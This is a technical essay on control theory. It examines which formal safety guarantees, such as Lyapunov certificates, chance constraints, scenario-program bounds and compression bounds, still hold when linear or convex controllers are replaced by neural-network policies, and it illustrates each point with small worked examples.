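# Which formal safety guarantees survive the move from convex controllers to neural policies

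## What a controller guarantee says and where convexity enters

Control theory is the study of how to make a physical system behave as intended by measuring it and acting on it, as a car's cruise control or an aircraft's autopilot does. Control engineers value guarantees, which are theorems that let them show, before switching a system on, that it will settle down or stay out of a dangerous region. Many of these theorems use convexity, a geometric property that makes optimization problems tractable. Engineers increasingly train neural networks as controllers, and these networks mostly lack convexity. Only some of the guarantees still hold for them. Knowing which ones hold matters outside control engineering too, because proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" require the same kind of proof about AI systems in general.

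The *plant* is the system under control, real or simulated. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps observations to actions. A *neural policy* is a policy computed by a neural network. The plant and policy running together form the *closed loop*, in which each action changes the plant's next state and therefore the next action. A *disturbance* is any outside influence on the plant other than the policy's actions, such as a gust of wind.

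### One plant, two policies

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the difficulties:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, x is the current state, x⁺ is the state one step later, u is the action and w is a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.1. Without an action or disturbance, the state grows by a fifth at every step. The linear policy u = −0.7x changes the system to x⁺ = 0.5x + w. A state that starts anywhere in [−1, 1] is then in [−0.6, 0.6] after one step and in [−0.4, 0.4] after two. These intervals shrink toward [−0.2, 0.2], and a state inside [−0.2, 0.2] never leaves it, since 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

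The second policy is a network with two neurons:

u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

Consider the linear policy u = −0.7x and the two-neuron network u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x). ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear element in modern networks, is the larger of z and 0. When x is positive, only the first neuron is active and the output is −0.7x. When x is negative, only the second is active and the output is 0.7(−x) = −0.7x. The two policies are therefore the same function and produce the same closed-loop trajectories. If a proof technique certifies the linear policy but fails on the network, the failure is due to the technique.

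### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) covers many techniques for learned controllers, including Lyapunov and barrier functions, predictive control, reachability analysis and sampling-based verification. Such techniques nearly always produce one of two types of statement.

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every state and disturbance in a stated set. For example, the arithmetic above proves that from any start in [−0.2, 0.2], and under any disturbances of size at most 0.1, the state stays in [−0.2, 0.2]. A *probabilistic guarantee* allows failures and bounds how often they happen. In its usual form, with confidence 1−δ over the data, the policy violates the requirement on a fresh draw of the uncertainty with probability at most ε. Here ε bounds the probability of a violation on the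 next run, and δ bounds the probability that the engineer collected a misleading sample.

Worst-case statements can be very cautious. In the running example, the state gets close to 0.2 only if the disturbance stays near full strength in the same direction for many steps. If the disturbances are independent and uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], the state's long-run standard deviation is about 0.067, a third of the worst-case bound. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) makes the same criticism of robust formulations, which often disregard the statistics of the uncertainty. The probabilistic statement gives a tighter number but requires the extra assumption that future disturbances come from the same source as the sampled ones.

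*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a system has a property, from *synthesis*, which designs a policy that enforces the property. Convexity helps with both, but synthesis depends on it more. Many of the methods are *sound* but not complete. They never declare an unsafe system safe, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

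### Three jobs for convexity

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A *convex problem* minimizes a convex function over a convex set. Every local optimum of such a problem is global, so a solver that can find no better point nearby has found the best solution.

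Control methods use convexity in the policy's parameters, the search for a certificate, and the shapes of the sets a proof tracks over time.

Convexity enters first through the controller's parameters. In the running example, a linear policy u = kx stabilizes the plant exactly when |1.2 + k| < 1, so the stabilizing gains form the interval from −2.2 to −0.2, and the average of any two is also stabilizing. This fails for a two-neuron network with free weights, u = a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x). The policy above has (a₁, a₂) = (−0.7, 0.7) and (b₁, b₂) = (1, −1). Swapping the two neurons gives (0.7, −0.7) and (−1, 1), which computes the same function. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the control input is zero and the state grows by a fifth at every step. The set of stabilizing weights is therefore nonconvex even for a two-neuron network that can represent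 a linear policy. This loss of convexity directly affects scenario programs, which impose a constraint only on sampled disturbances, because their standard theorem uses convexity in the parameters to cap the number of support constraints (the sampled constraints whose removal changes the solution).

A *certificate* is a function or other object whose checked properties imply that the closed loop is safe or stable. For the running example without disturbance, V(x) = x² works because it drops to a quarter of its value at each step, so the state approaches zero. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu with a fixed-gain controller u = Kx, engineers look for a positive definite matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx always decreases. This condition is linear in P, so the search is a convex problem. With a neural network in the loop, the decrease condition is no longer a single matrix inequality, and even checking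 one proposed certificate can be hard.

Third, convexity makes sets of states easier to track. A linear closed loop maps an interval to an interval and a polytope (a shape with flat faces) to a polytope, so a program can follow all possible states by following a few corners. ReLU can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one. For example, the hidden layer of the two-neuron network sends x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). As x runs over [−1, 1], that pair traces an L with one arm along each axis, meeting at the origin. The L is not convex because it contains the tips (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5). A method that handles only convex sets has to cover the L with a larger set, and the extra points carry over into the next step. Limiting this excess is a large part of neural network verification, the computation of bounds on what a network can output.

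### Linear policies are nonconvex too, until the variables change

Most linear design problems are nonconvex as first written and become convex only after a change of variables, so linear and neural control cannot be distinguished simply by calling one convex and the other nonconvex.

Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, give an example close to the running one. The plant is x⁺ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 1, the action must satisfy |u| ≤ 3, and the state starts at zero. The policy uses one gain at step one, u₁ = L₁x₁, and another at step two, u₂ = L₂x₂. Since x₂ already contains the effect of u₁, the second action works out as

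u₂ = L₂(1 + L₁)w₀ + L₂w₁,

with the two unknowns multiplied together. The action limit holds for all disturbances exactly when |L₁| ≤ 3 and |L₂(1 + L₁)| + |L₂| ≤ 3. The gains (L₁, L₂) = (−1, 3) pass, and so do (2, 0.75). Their midpoint (0.5, 1.875) gives 4.69 in the second condition and fails. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) traces the problem to the same cause: the state that the gain multiplies is itself a function of the decision variables.

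Letting the action depend on past disturbances instead of past states solves this problem. A policy that sees the full state can recover each disturbance by subtracting the predicted state from the observed one. With u₁ = M₁₀w₀ and u₂ = M₂₀w₀ + M₂₁w₁, the limits become |M₁₀| ≤ 3 and |M₂₀| + |M₂₁| ≤ 3, which describe a convex set. In the coordinates (M₁₀, M₂₀, M₂₁), the two passing policies are (−1, 0, 3) and (2, 2.25, 0.75). Their midpoint, (0.5, 1.125, 1.875), also passes, with |M₂₀| + |M₂₁| exactly 3.

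Goulart and Kerrigan prove that every affine state-feedback policy with memory of earlier states has an equivalent disturbance-feedback policy that produces the same actions and states, and vice versa. For example, the midpoint policy in state-feedback form is u₂ = 1.875x₂ − 1.6875x₁, which uses the earlier state x₁ as well as the current one. If the designer forbids memory or imposes some other structure on the gains, the equivalence generally fails. *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints* reports that the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon length N, and that each solver iteration takes time of order N⁶ if the solver exploits no structure.

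Searching for a stabilizing gain and its certificate together requires a different substitution, because the decrease condition on V contains products of the unknowns K and P. Substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ turns the condition into a requirement that a matrix with Q in its diagonal blocks and AQ + BY and its transpose in the others be positive definite. This is a linear matrix inequality, which Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993) define in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* as a constraint requiring an affine combination of symmetric matrices to be positive semidefinite. The solver finds Q and Y, which give the gain K = YQ⁻¹.

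*Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. For the continuous-time plant ẋ = −x + u + w with u = kx, the worst effect that a disturbance of limited energy can have on a weighted mix of state and action is √(0.1 + k²)/(1 − k), a nonconvex function of k. Introducing an auxiliary variable p > 0 and substituting y = k/p and x = 1/p (not the state x) turns the problem into minimization over a convex set. The minimum is about 0.30, at k = −0.1.

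Both substitutions rely on the plant and the policy being linear. In the first, the policy multiplies the state by a gain K, so the product KQ can be treated as a single new unknown. In the second, the actions are weighted sums of the disturbances, so the weights can be the unknowns. A general neural network has no single gain K to combine with Q, and its actions are no longer affine in the disturbances once a ReLU switches on or off.

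### Nonconvexity need not ruin a guarantee

Searching over the policy directly, as reinforcement learning does, avoids the change of variables, and it provably works for one classical problem, the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). The problem is to find the gain that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and actions on a linear plant. In the running example, with no disturbance, equal weights and a start at x = 1, the cost of a gain k is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 + k)²). This cost goes to infinity at both ends of the interval of stabilizing gains and reaches its minimum near k = −0.79.

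With more state variables the picture gets worse. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that from three state variables upward there are LQR problems in which two gains have finite cost and their midpoint has infinite cost. They then prove that gradient descent finds the best gain regardless. The key is an inequality called gradient domination:

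C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖².

C(K) is the cost of gain K, K* is the best gain, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. Where the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero, so the search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal gain. Gradient domination alone is not enough to prove convergence, because the cost has no uniform smoothness near the boundary where the plant goes unstable. Fazel and colleagues use a weaker "almost smoothness" property, which holds away from the boundary, to show that the gap to the optimum shrinks geometrically. For one of their update rules, a Gauss-Newton step, the cost falls at every iteration. Since a destabilizing gain has infinite cost, every gain along the way stabilizes the plant.

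The result extends to a model-free search that uses only simulations. The algorithm perturbs the gain at random, simulates each perturbed version and combines the costs into a gradient estimate. It reaches the optimum to any chosen accuracy, with high probability, using polynomially many simulations. It must start from a stabilizing gain, which is a significant requirement when the plant is unstable.

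This nonconvex problem is well behaved largely because a change of variables makes it convex. The convergence proof in *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) substitutes K = YX⁻¹, where X plays the role of Q, and transfers the behaviour of gradient descent on the convex version back to the original. Zheng and colleagues generalize the idea to any problem that a smooth invertible map, possibly with auxiliary variables, takes to a convex one. They show that every stationary point of such a problem outside a degenerate class is a global optimum. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) uses such a map to bound the complexity of a search that uses only cost values, for the worst-case criterion in the small example above.

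These theorems show that a nonconvex parameter space does not necessarily make a policy hard to optimize. But they rely on hidden convexity in linear problems, and none of them covers neural policies. Even in linear control, Zheng and colleagues note that when the policy sees only noisy measurements of part of the state, the set of stabilizing policies can be disconnected and the cost can have spurious stationary points. Fazel and colleagues left robustness to a wrong model as an open problem for the model-free setting.

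### Every guarantee is relative to a model

That last gap is older than neural control. The continuous-time LQR has a margin for error. The closed loop stays stable if the actuator's true strength is at least half its nominal value, or if the loop's phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. Flight-control engineers still rely on this margin, as in *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), where it holds at every design point.

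In practice the policy rarely sees the full state. The standard extension, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that this extension has no guaranteed stability margins. In his counterexample, which has two state variables, changing the weights and the noise level can make the tolerated error in the actuator's strength arbitrarily small. For a discrete-time version, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports stability only while the loop's gain stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value, so an increase of less than 0.1% can destabilize the system. For comparison, the linear policy of the running example works for any factor between about 0.29 and 3.14.

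LQG has a convex reformulation and an exact solution, so the fragile policy is the optimum of the problem as posed. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) adds that each LQG design tolerates some model error, but no single amount holds for every instance. Learning from data does not avoid this fragility. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that turns a fixed dataset into a stabilizing linear policy, and shows that variants of Doyle's example can require very large datasets.

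The running example has a milder version of the same problem. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.6x + w, and persistent disturbances can drive the state toward 0.25. The proof that the state stays within 0.2 is correct only for the plant with coefficient 1.2. This error affects the linear policy and its two-neuron copy equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

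### Three tests for a guarantee

Even when the model stays the same, a guarantee for a linear policy must pass three tests to carry over to a neural one. First, the theorem must still be true when the policy is a network. Second, a computer must be able to produce the certificate or bound in practical time for networks and plants of realistic size. Third, the bound must be useful. "The failure probability is at most 1" is correct for every policy, so it gives no information about any particular one. Such a bound is called *vacuous*.

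A guarantee *survives* if the theorem and a useful bound both carry over. It *weakens* if they carry over only with looser numbers, on smaller problems or for restricted kinds of network. It *fails* if the statement becomes false, vacuous or impractical to compute. A theorem may hold unchanged for any network even though the only computable bound is vacuous.

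## Chance constraints and convex scenario programs

A designer can write a probabilistic guarantee directly into the optimization problem. Let θ stand for the numbers to choose, such as gains or network weights, and let ξ stand for one draw of the uncertainty, such as a sequence of disturbances. Define F(θ, ξ) so that it is positive exactly when the policy with parameters θ violates the requirement under ξ. A *chance constraint* is the condition

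P(F(θ, ξ) > 0) ≤ ε.

The left side is the policy's risk, written V(θ) from here on. A chance-constrained program minimizes the objective over all θ whose risk is at most ε.

Chance-constrained programs are hard even when every part of them looks simple. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that simulation may be the only way to check the risk, and that it requires too much computation when the allowed risk ε is small. Observing a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million runs. Even for a linear inequality whose coefficients are uniformly distributed in a box, no algorithm can efficiently compute the risk to high accuracy unless P = NP.

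The set of acceptable choices can also be nonconvex even when each scenario's constraint is convex. Suppose an action u must be at least 1 in scenario A and at most −1 in scenario B, and is otherwise unrestricted. A and B each occur 5% of the time. With ε = 0.05, u = 1 and u = −1 both pass because each fails in only one scenario. Their midpoint, u = 0, fails in both, so its risk is 10%. A single linear inequality with normally distributed coefficients avoids both difficulties when ε is below one half, but Nemirovski and Shapiro call that combination a "rare commodity".

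### Conditional value at risk

The usual way out is a *safe approximation*, a condition that implies the chance constraint and is easier to optimize over. To build one, take any t > 0 and consider the function max(0, 1 + z/t). It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever z is positive. Setting z = F(θ, ξ) and averaging over ξ gives

P(F(θ, ξ) > 0) ≤ E[max(0, 1 + F(θ, ξ)/t)].

The chance constraint holds if the right side is at most ε for some t. Optimizing over t gives the condition that the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of F at level 1−ε is at most zero. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of F over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. The CVaR condition is stricter than the chance constraint, which only requires F to be at most zero at the best outcome within that fraction.

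In the running example, if the plant starts at x = 0 under the linear policy, its next state is just the disturbance w, which is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. For the state to exceed a limit c at most 5% of the time, c must be at least 0.09. The CVaR condition is stricter and requires c ≥ 0.095, the average of the worst 5% of disturbances. At c = 0.095, the state exceeds the limit only 2.5% of the time.

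When F is convex in θ for every ξ, the CVaR condition is convex too, and Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other bound built from a function of this kind is tighter. Because the expectation can still be hard to compute, they also develop a looser version that replaces the piecewise linear function with an exponential. The resulting convex program doesn't grow as ε shrinks, but it requires independent random components with known, well-behaved distributions. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) surveys both simulation-based and simulation-free approximations.

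The inequality above does not require convexity. If the true CVaR of a neural policy is at most zero, its risk is at most ε, however the engineer found the weights. But F is no longer convex in θ, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local optimum or fail to find an acceptable policy when one exists.

In practice nobody knows the expectation, so engineers average over samples, often the same ones that shaped the policy. This is a problem for convex designs too. Suppose an engineer sets the limit c to the largest of 20 sampled disturbances. The worst 5% of 20 samples is one sample, so the CVaR estimate is zero and c passes. But the true probability of exceeding c is more than 5% whenever none of the 20 samples fell in the top 5% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This design fitted only one number, and a network with thousands of weights has much more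 room to fit its training samples, so a CVaR estimate from those samples does not certify anything by itself.

### The convex scenario theorem

The 36% is the simplest case of a general theorem about *scenario programs*. In a scenario program, the designer draws N independent scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N and chooses the θ that minimizes the objective subject to F(θ, ξᵢ) ≤ 0 for every i. Call this solution θ_N. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gave an explicit bound on its risk. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) replaced it with the tightest bound that holds for convex programs in general.

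The theorem assumes that the cost and every constraint are convex in θ, that the sampled program has a solution, and that a fixed rule breaks ties. It holds for any distribution of ξ, even an unknown one, as long as the draws are independent.

A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints (those whose removal changes the solution). This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, some d+1 of them already have none. Let J be the cost of the optimal solution θ_N, and let H be the set of all θ that cost less than J. H is convex, and no point in H satisfies all N sampled constraints, because θ_N is optimal. By Helly's theorem, some d+1 of these N+1 sets have no common point. H must be one of them, because θ_N lies in all the others. So d of the sampled constraints rule out any cost below J, and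 removing a constraint outside those d doesn't change the solution.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Consider first a *fully supported* problem, one that has exactly d support constraints with probability 1. Solve it with only d scenarios, let v be the risk of the solution, and let G be the unknown distribution function of v. Now draw m ≥ d scenarios and single out d of them. Those d are the support constraints exactly when the solution they produce also satisfies the other m−d scenarios, which has probability (1−v)^(m−d). There are C(m,d) ways to single out d scenarios and exactly one of them is right, so the probabilities sum to 1:

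C(m,d) ∫₀¹ (1−v)^(m−d) dG(v) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is G(v) = v^d. The cost, the constraints and the distribution of ξ have all dropped out. Setting m = N, keeping only risks above ε and integrating by parts gives

P(V(θ_N) > ε) = Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)^{N−i}.

The sum is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1, it is (1−ε)^N, as in the example with 20 disturbances.

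For convex problems with fewer support constraints, the equality becomes an upper bound. Campi and Garatti prove this by growing a ball around the solution until it touches enough constraints. The ball's risk is never smaller than that of the solution at its centre. Their example uses 1,650 random points in the plane. Finding the narrowest strip that contains all the points is a fully supported problem with three variables, so the probability that the strip captures at least 99% of the distribution is exactly the value from the formula, about 1 − 10⁻⁵. Finding the smallest disc that contains them also involves three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine the disc, so the same value is only a lower bound. The earlier bound is uninformative in this example because it only guarantees a probability of at least −47.4.

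### How many scenarios

A simpler sufficient condition, which Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use to certify a drone-racing policy, is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here β is the allowed probability of a misleading sample, called δ in the previous section. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the previous section's two-step disturbance-feedback policy needs at most 673 scenarios, because it has three unknowns (d = 3). A small neural network with 10,000 parameters (d = 10,000) needs about 400,600 under the same condition. Summing the binomial terms directly lowers these numbers to 374 and about 210,000. Lowering β adds far fewer scenarios than this increase in d. Under the condition, going from β = 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² adds only 553, whatever d is.

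*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to learning from an expert's demonstrations and shows that the growth with d is not an artefact of the proof. The decision rule picks the action with the highest score, and the score is linear in d unknown parameters, so each demonstration adds a convex constraint. With T demonstrations, the probability of missing the expert's action on a new case shrinks in proportion to d/T. The paper proves that this rate is the best possible for estimators that agree with all the demonstrations. The features in the score can be any functions fixed in advance, so a frozen network could supply them while training adjusts only the final linear layer.

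A low risk also does not guarantee worst-case performance. Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, give a convex example with one decision variable x in [0, 1] and an uncertainty vector uniform in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. The problem is to choose x to minimize the worst value of xr − r², where r is the largest absolute value among the vector's entries. The true optimum is 0. In 100 dimensions, however, r is above 0.9 in all but about 3 draws in 100,000, so with 1,000 samples the computed optimum is almost always below −0.81. The theorem is still correct, because the scenarios that the sample missed are very improbable. A disturbance sequence over 100 time steps is a vector of this kind, and the persistent push that drives a plant to its limit is one of its improbable values.

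### Why the theorem fails for a network

For a neural policy, the dimension argument breaks down at Helly's theorem, which requires convex sets. A network with one trainable number is enough to show it. Let the policy observe a state s and compute

u = ReLU(0.6 − ReLU(s − θ) − ReLU(θ − s)), with θ ≥ 1.

The two inner neurons add up to |s − θ|, so the action is positive when θ lies within 0.6 of s and zero otherwise. Suppose the action must be zero, s is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and training finds the smallest θ that satisfies this requirement on the sampled states. If the sample contains each of the ten states once, the answer is θ = 10.6. Removing s = 4 lowers the answer to θ = 3.6. Removing any other state also lowers it, so this program has one variable and ten support constraints.

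The formula is then false. For 20 draws, d = 1 and ε = 0.09, it bounds the probability of a risk above 9% by 0.91²⁰, about 15%. But whenever the sample misses a state, the trained θ breaks the requirement at exactly one state, so its risk is 10%. Twenty draws miss at least one of the ten states 79% of the time.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, draw a similar picture with two variables and six constraints, all of them support constraints. For mixed-integer programs, where some variables must be whole numbers, researchers have found an upper bound on the number of support constraints, but Campi and colleagues describe it as very large. They instead count after solving, which leads to the compression bounds in the next section.

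Even if a network's program had few support constraints, the theorem would apply only to its exact optimum, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. Software for the convex theory reflects this restriction. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first user-friendly toolbox for data-driven convex optimization with scenario guarantees. It handles linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, and assumes a unique solution for every sample.

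The convex theorem remains useful for a network that has finished training. The dimension d counts only the decision variables in the sampled program, so frozen weights add nothing to it. Smith and colleagues use this to bound how far apart two trajectories can drift when they start close together and receive the same actions from a learned policy. They sample pairs of starting states, simulate both trajectories, and solve for the smallest upper bound on the observed gaps at time t. That bound is the program's only variable, so 593 scenarios suffice at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, however large the network is.

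The theorem covers each time step separately, but the paper applies the same ε to the whole trajectory. This seems too generous, because the failure probabilities of the individual steps can add up. Treating the bounds for all T steps as a single program with T variables would fix this without changing the computed bounds. For 20 steps, it would raise the number of scenarios required from 593 to 1,353.

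### Bounds that hold before training

A guarantee for the training process has to cover every network that training might return. The crudest way to get one is to count the possible policies. Suppose training always picks from a list of M policies fixed before any data arrive. A policy with risk above ε satisfies all N independent scenarios with probability below (1−ε)^N, so the chance that any such policy on the list satisfies them all is at most M(1−ε)^N.

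A network with 10,000 weights, each a 32-bit number, is one of at most 2^320,000 networks. At ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, about 4.4 million scenarios are enough, eleven times the figure from the convex condition. This bound holds for any architecture and training method, as long as the final policy satisfies every sampled scenario. A fast simulator can produce 4.4 million runs, but the required number grows with the number of weights, and a network with ten million weights would require more than four billion.

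*Covering numbers* extend the count to weights that vary continuously. This approach uses a finite list of policies, chosen so that every policy is close to one on the list. Because nearby policies behave slightly differently, the sampled constraints must hold with a margin. The list grows exponentially with the number of weights, and N depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so N again grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Samari and colleagues describe methods that grid the states and actions instead and use a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between grid points. For deterministic systems, these methods give guarantees without any failure probability, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. For a drone with 12 state variables, ten grid points per axis already means a trillion samples.

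The room to spare can also replace the dimension altogether. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, requires F(θ, ξᵢ) ≤ −γ on every sample, for a margin γ > 0 chosen in advance. With probability at least 1−β, every θ that meets this requirement then satisfies

V(θ) ≤ (2/γ)R_N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions F(θ, ·) can match random plus and minus signs on N samples. For a broad class of constraints that includes polynomials, R_N is at most a constant over √N, and the constant depends on the size of the parameters and not on how many there are. The bound covers any θ in the search domain that keeps the margin, so it doesn't matter whether training found the optimum.

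A network with one hidden ReLU layer fits Lauer's class if the requirement concerns a single step. In the running example, suppose the policy is u = −ReLU(c₁x) + ReLU(−c₂x) with c₁ and c₂ between 0 and 1, x is drawn from [−1, 1], and the next state must stay within [−1, 1]. Setting c₁ = c₂ = 0.7 keeps the next state within [−0.6, 0.6], a margin of 0.4. With that margin, the bound requires about 64,000 samples at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. With the signs fixed this way, the one-step problem is convex in c₁ and c₂, and the convex condition requires only 633 samples.

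The margin bound helps when there are many parameters and their total size stays small. In one setting with ε = 0.03, Lauer finds that it beats the convex bound when there are at least 573 variables. However, the number of samples it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and a wide margin may worsen the objective or leave no acceptable policy. Lauer also derives a version from covering numbers that shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, but its constants are so large that the gain appears mostly beyond 100,000 samples. For the two-neuron policy above, this version would require more than 30 million samples. Over several time steps, the weights multiply one another, as the feedback gains did in the previous section, so the one-step calculation no longer applies directly.

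The older measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Each policy sorts scenarios into those it satisfies and those it violates. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of scenarios that the available policies can sort in every possible way. If it is finite, and the chosen policy satisfies every sample, a sample size fixed in advance guarantees low risk for any distribution. This result does not require convexity either, but the sample sizes are very large. Lauer's form of the bound calls for about 370 million samples when the VC dimension is 10,000 and ε = 0.05. Sharper forms for policies that satisfy every sample call for fewer, but still many more than the convex theorem. For a controller, the relevant VC dimension is that of the whole closed loop, in which the network acts at every time step, not that of the network alone.

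A scenario decision rule can have a guarantee even if its VC dimension is infinite. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) constructs such a rule, with a sample size fixed in advance. If one sampled constraint is stricter than all the others, the rule follows it, and otherwise the rule makes the most cautious decision available. The guarantee holds because two well-chosen samples are always enough to reproduce the rule's decision. In ordinary binary classification, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee. Berger and Jungers derive a weaker condition that every scenario method with such a guarantee must satisfy, and conjecture that it is also sufficient under some assumptions. Their example suggests that measuring everything a network could represent may be the wrong way to decide whether a guarantee is possible,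 since the guarantee there comes from how the rule uses its data.

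## Compression bounds for nonconvex and learned policies

The convex scenario theorem lets an engineer calculate how many scenarios to draw before solving the problem, because the number of decision variables caps the number of support constraints. Neural policies have no useful cap of this kind. To use a *compression* bound, the engineer first trains the policy, then looks for a small subset of the N scenarios that is enough to rebuild the same policy, and computes the risk bound from the size k of that subset.

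In the previous section, the convex formula gave a false guarantee for a one-parameter network whose action must be zero in states 1 to 10. If the engineer draws 1,000 states, the sample almost certainly contains all ten, and training returns θ = 10.6. Training on just one copy of each of the ten states returns the same value, so k = 10. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the equation explained below bounds the risk at 3.8%. The bound is correct but loose, since the true risk is zero.

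### Solve first, then count

The idea goes back to a 1986 report by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth on data compression and learning. Its core is a short argument. Pick k of the N scenarios in advance and build a policy from them. The other N−k scenarios had no influence on this policy, so they act as a fresh test. If the policy's risk is above ε, it passes that test with probability below (1−ε)^(N−k). There are C(N,k) ways to pick the k scenarios, so the probability that any of the resulting policies is this risky and still passes is at most

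C(N,k)(1−ε)^(N−k).

This bound resembles the one in the previous section for a fixed list of M policies, except that the list now has one entry for each subset of k scenarios, however many weights the network has.

Since k is unknown until training ends, the engineer divides δ evenly among the N possible sizes from 0 to N−1. Solving for ε gives

ε(k) = 1 − (δ / (N·C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)).

Campi and colleagues prove this bound for any decision rule whose output satisfies all the sampled constraints. The rule can be an algorithm such as gradient descent that stops at a suboptimal solution, whereas the convex theorem requires the global optimum. With N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the risk is at most 5.4% for a policy that depends on 6 scenarios and at most 7.7% for one that depends on 11.

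Also in 2018, Campi and Garatti proposed a sharper bound for mostly convex problems in *Wait and judge*. It uses the number of support constraints counted after solving the scenario program instead of assuming the maximum. In the smallest-disc problem from the previous section, an engineer who finds that two points determine the disc can use k = 2 instead of 3.

The wait-and-judge theorem assumes *non-degeneracy*, which means that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution with probability 1. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) reviews the earlier proofs and finds that, under this assumption, they use convexity only to cap the number of support scenarios. A nonconvex problem with a known cap would therefore have the same guarantee.

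Non-degeneracy is a mild assumption only for convex problems, and the ten-state network violates it. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about a hundred copies of each state, so removing any single draw leaves θ unchanged. By the strict definition, the program therefore has no support constraints, yet it takes ten draws to reproduce θ. Garatti and Campi later proved the sharper bound without assuming non-degeneracy. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) states this version of the theorem for any scenario program that has a unique optimal solution for every sample, where k is the size of the smallest subset of scenarios that gives the same solution.

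### The preference property

The sharper bound relies on a property of how the rule selects its subset. A *compression function* c maps any collection of samples U to a part of it, c(U). It is *preferent* if, whenever c(U) = T,

c(V) = T for every V with T ⊆ V ⊆ U.

A compression function is preferent if deleting samples it did not select never changes its selection. A function that keeps only the largest sample is preferent, because that sample stays the largest when others are deleted. A function that keeps the sample closest to the average is not, because deleting an outlier moves the average and may change which sample is closest.

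Let φ be the probability that adding one new sample to the selected subset changes the selection. In a scenario program, φ is at least as large as the risk, because adding a scenario that the solution violates forces a different solution and so changes the selected subset. An upper bound on φ is therefore also an upper bound on the risk.

In 2023, Campi and Garatti proved such a bound for every preferent compression, whether or not it comes from an optimization problem. With confidence 1−δ, φ is at most ε(k,N,δ), where k is the number of selected samples. For k < N, this ε is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

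C(N,k)(1−ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m,k)(1−ε)^(m−k).

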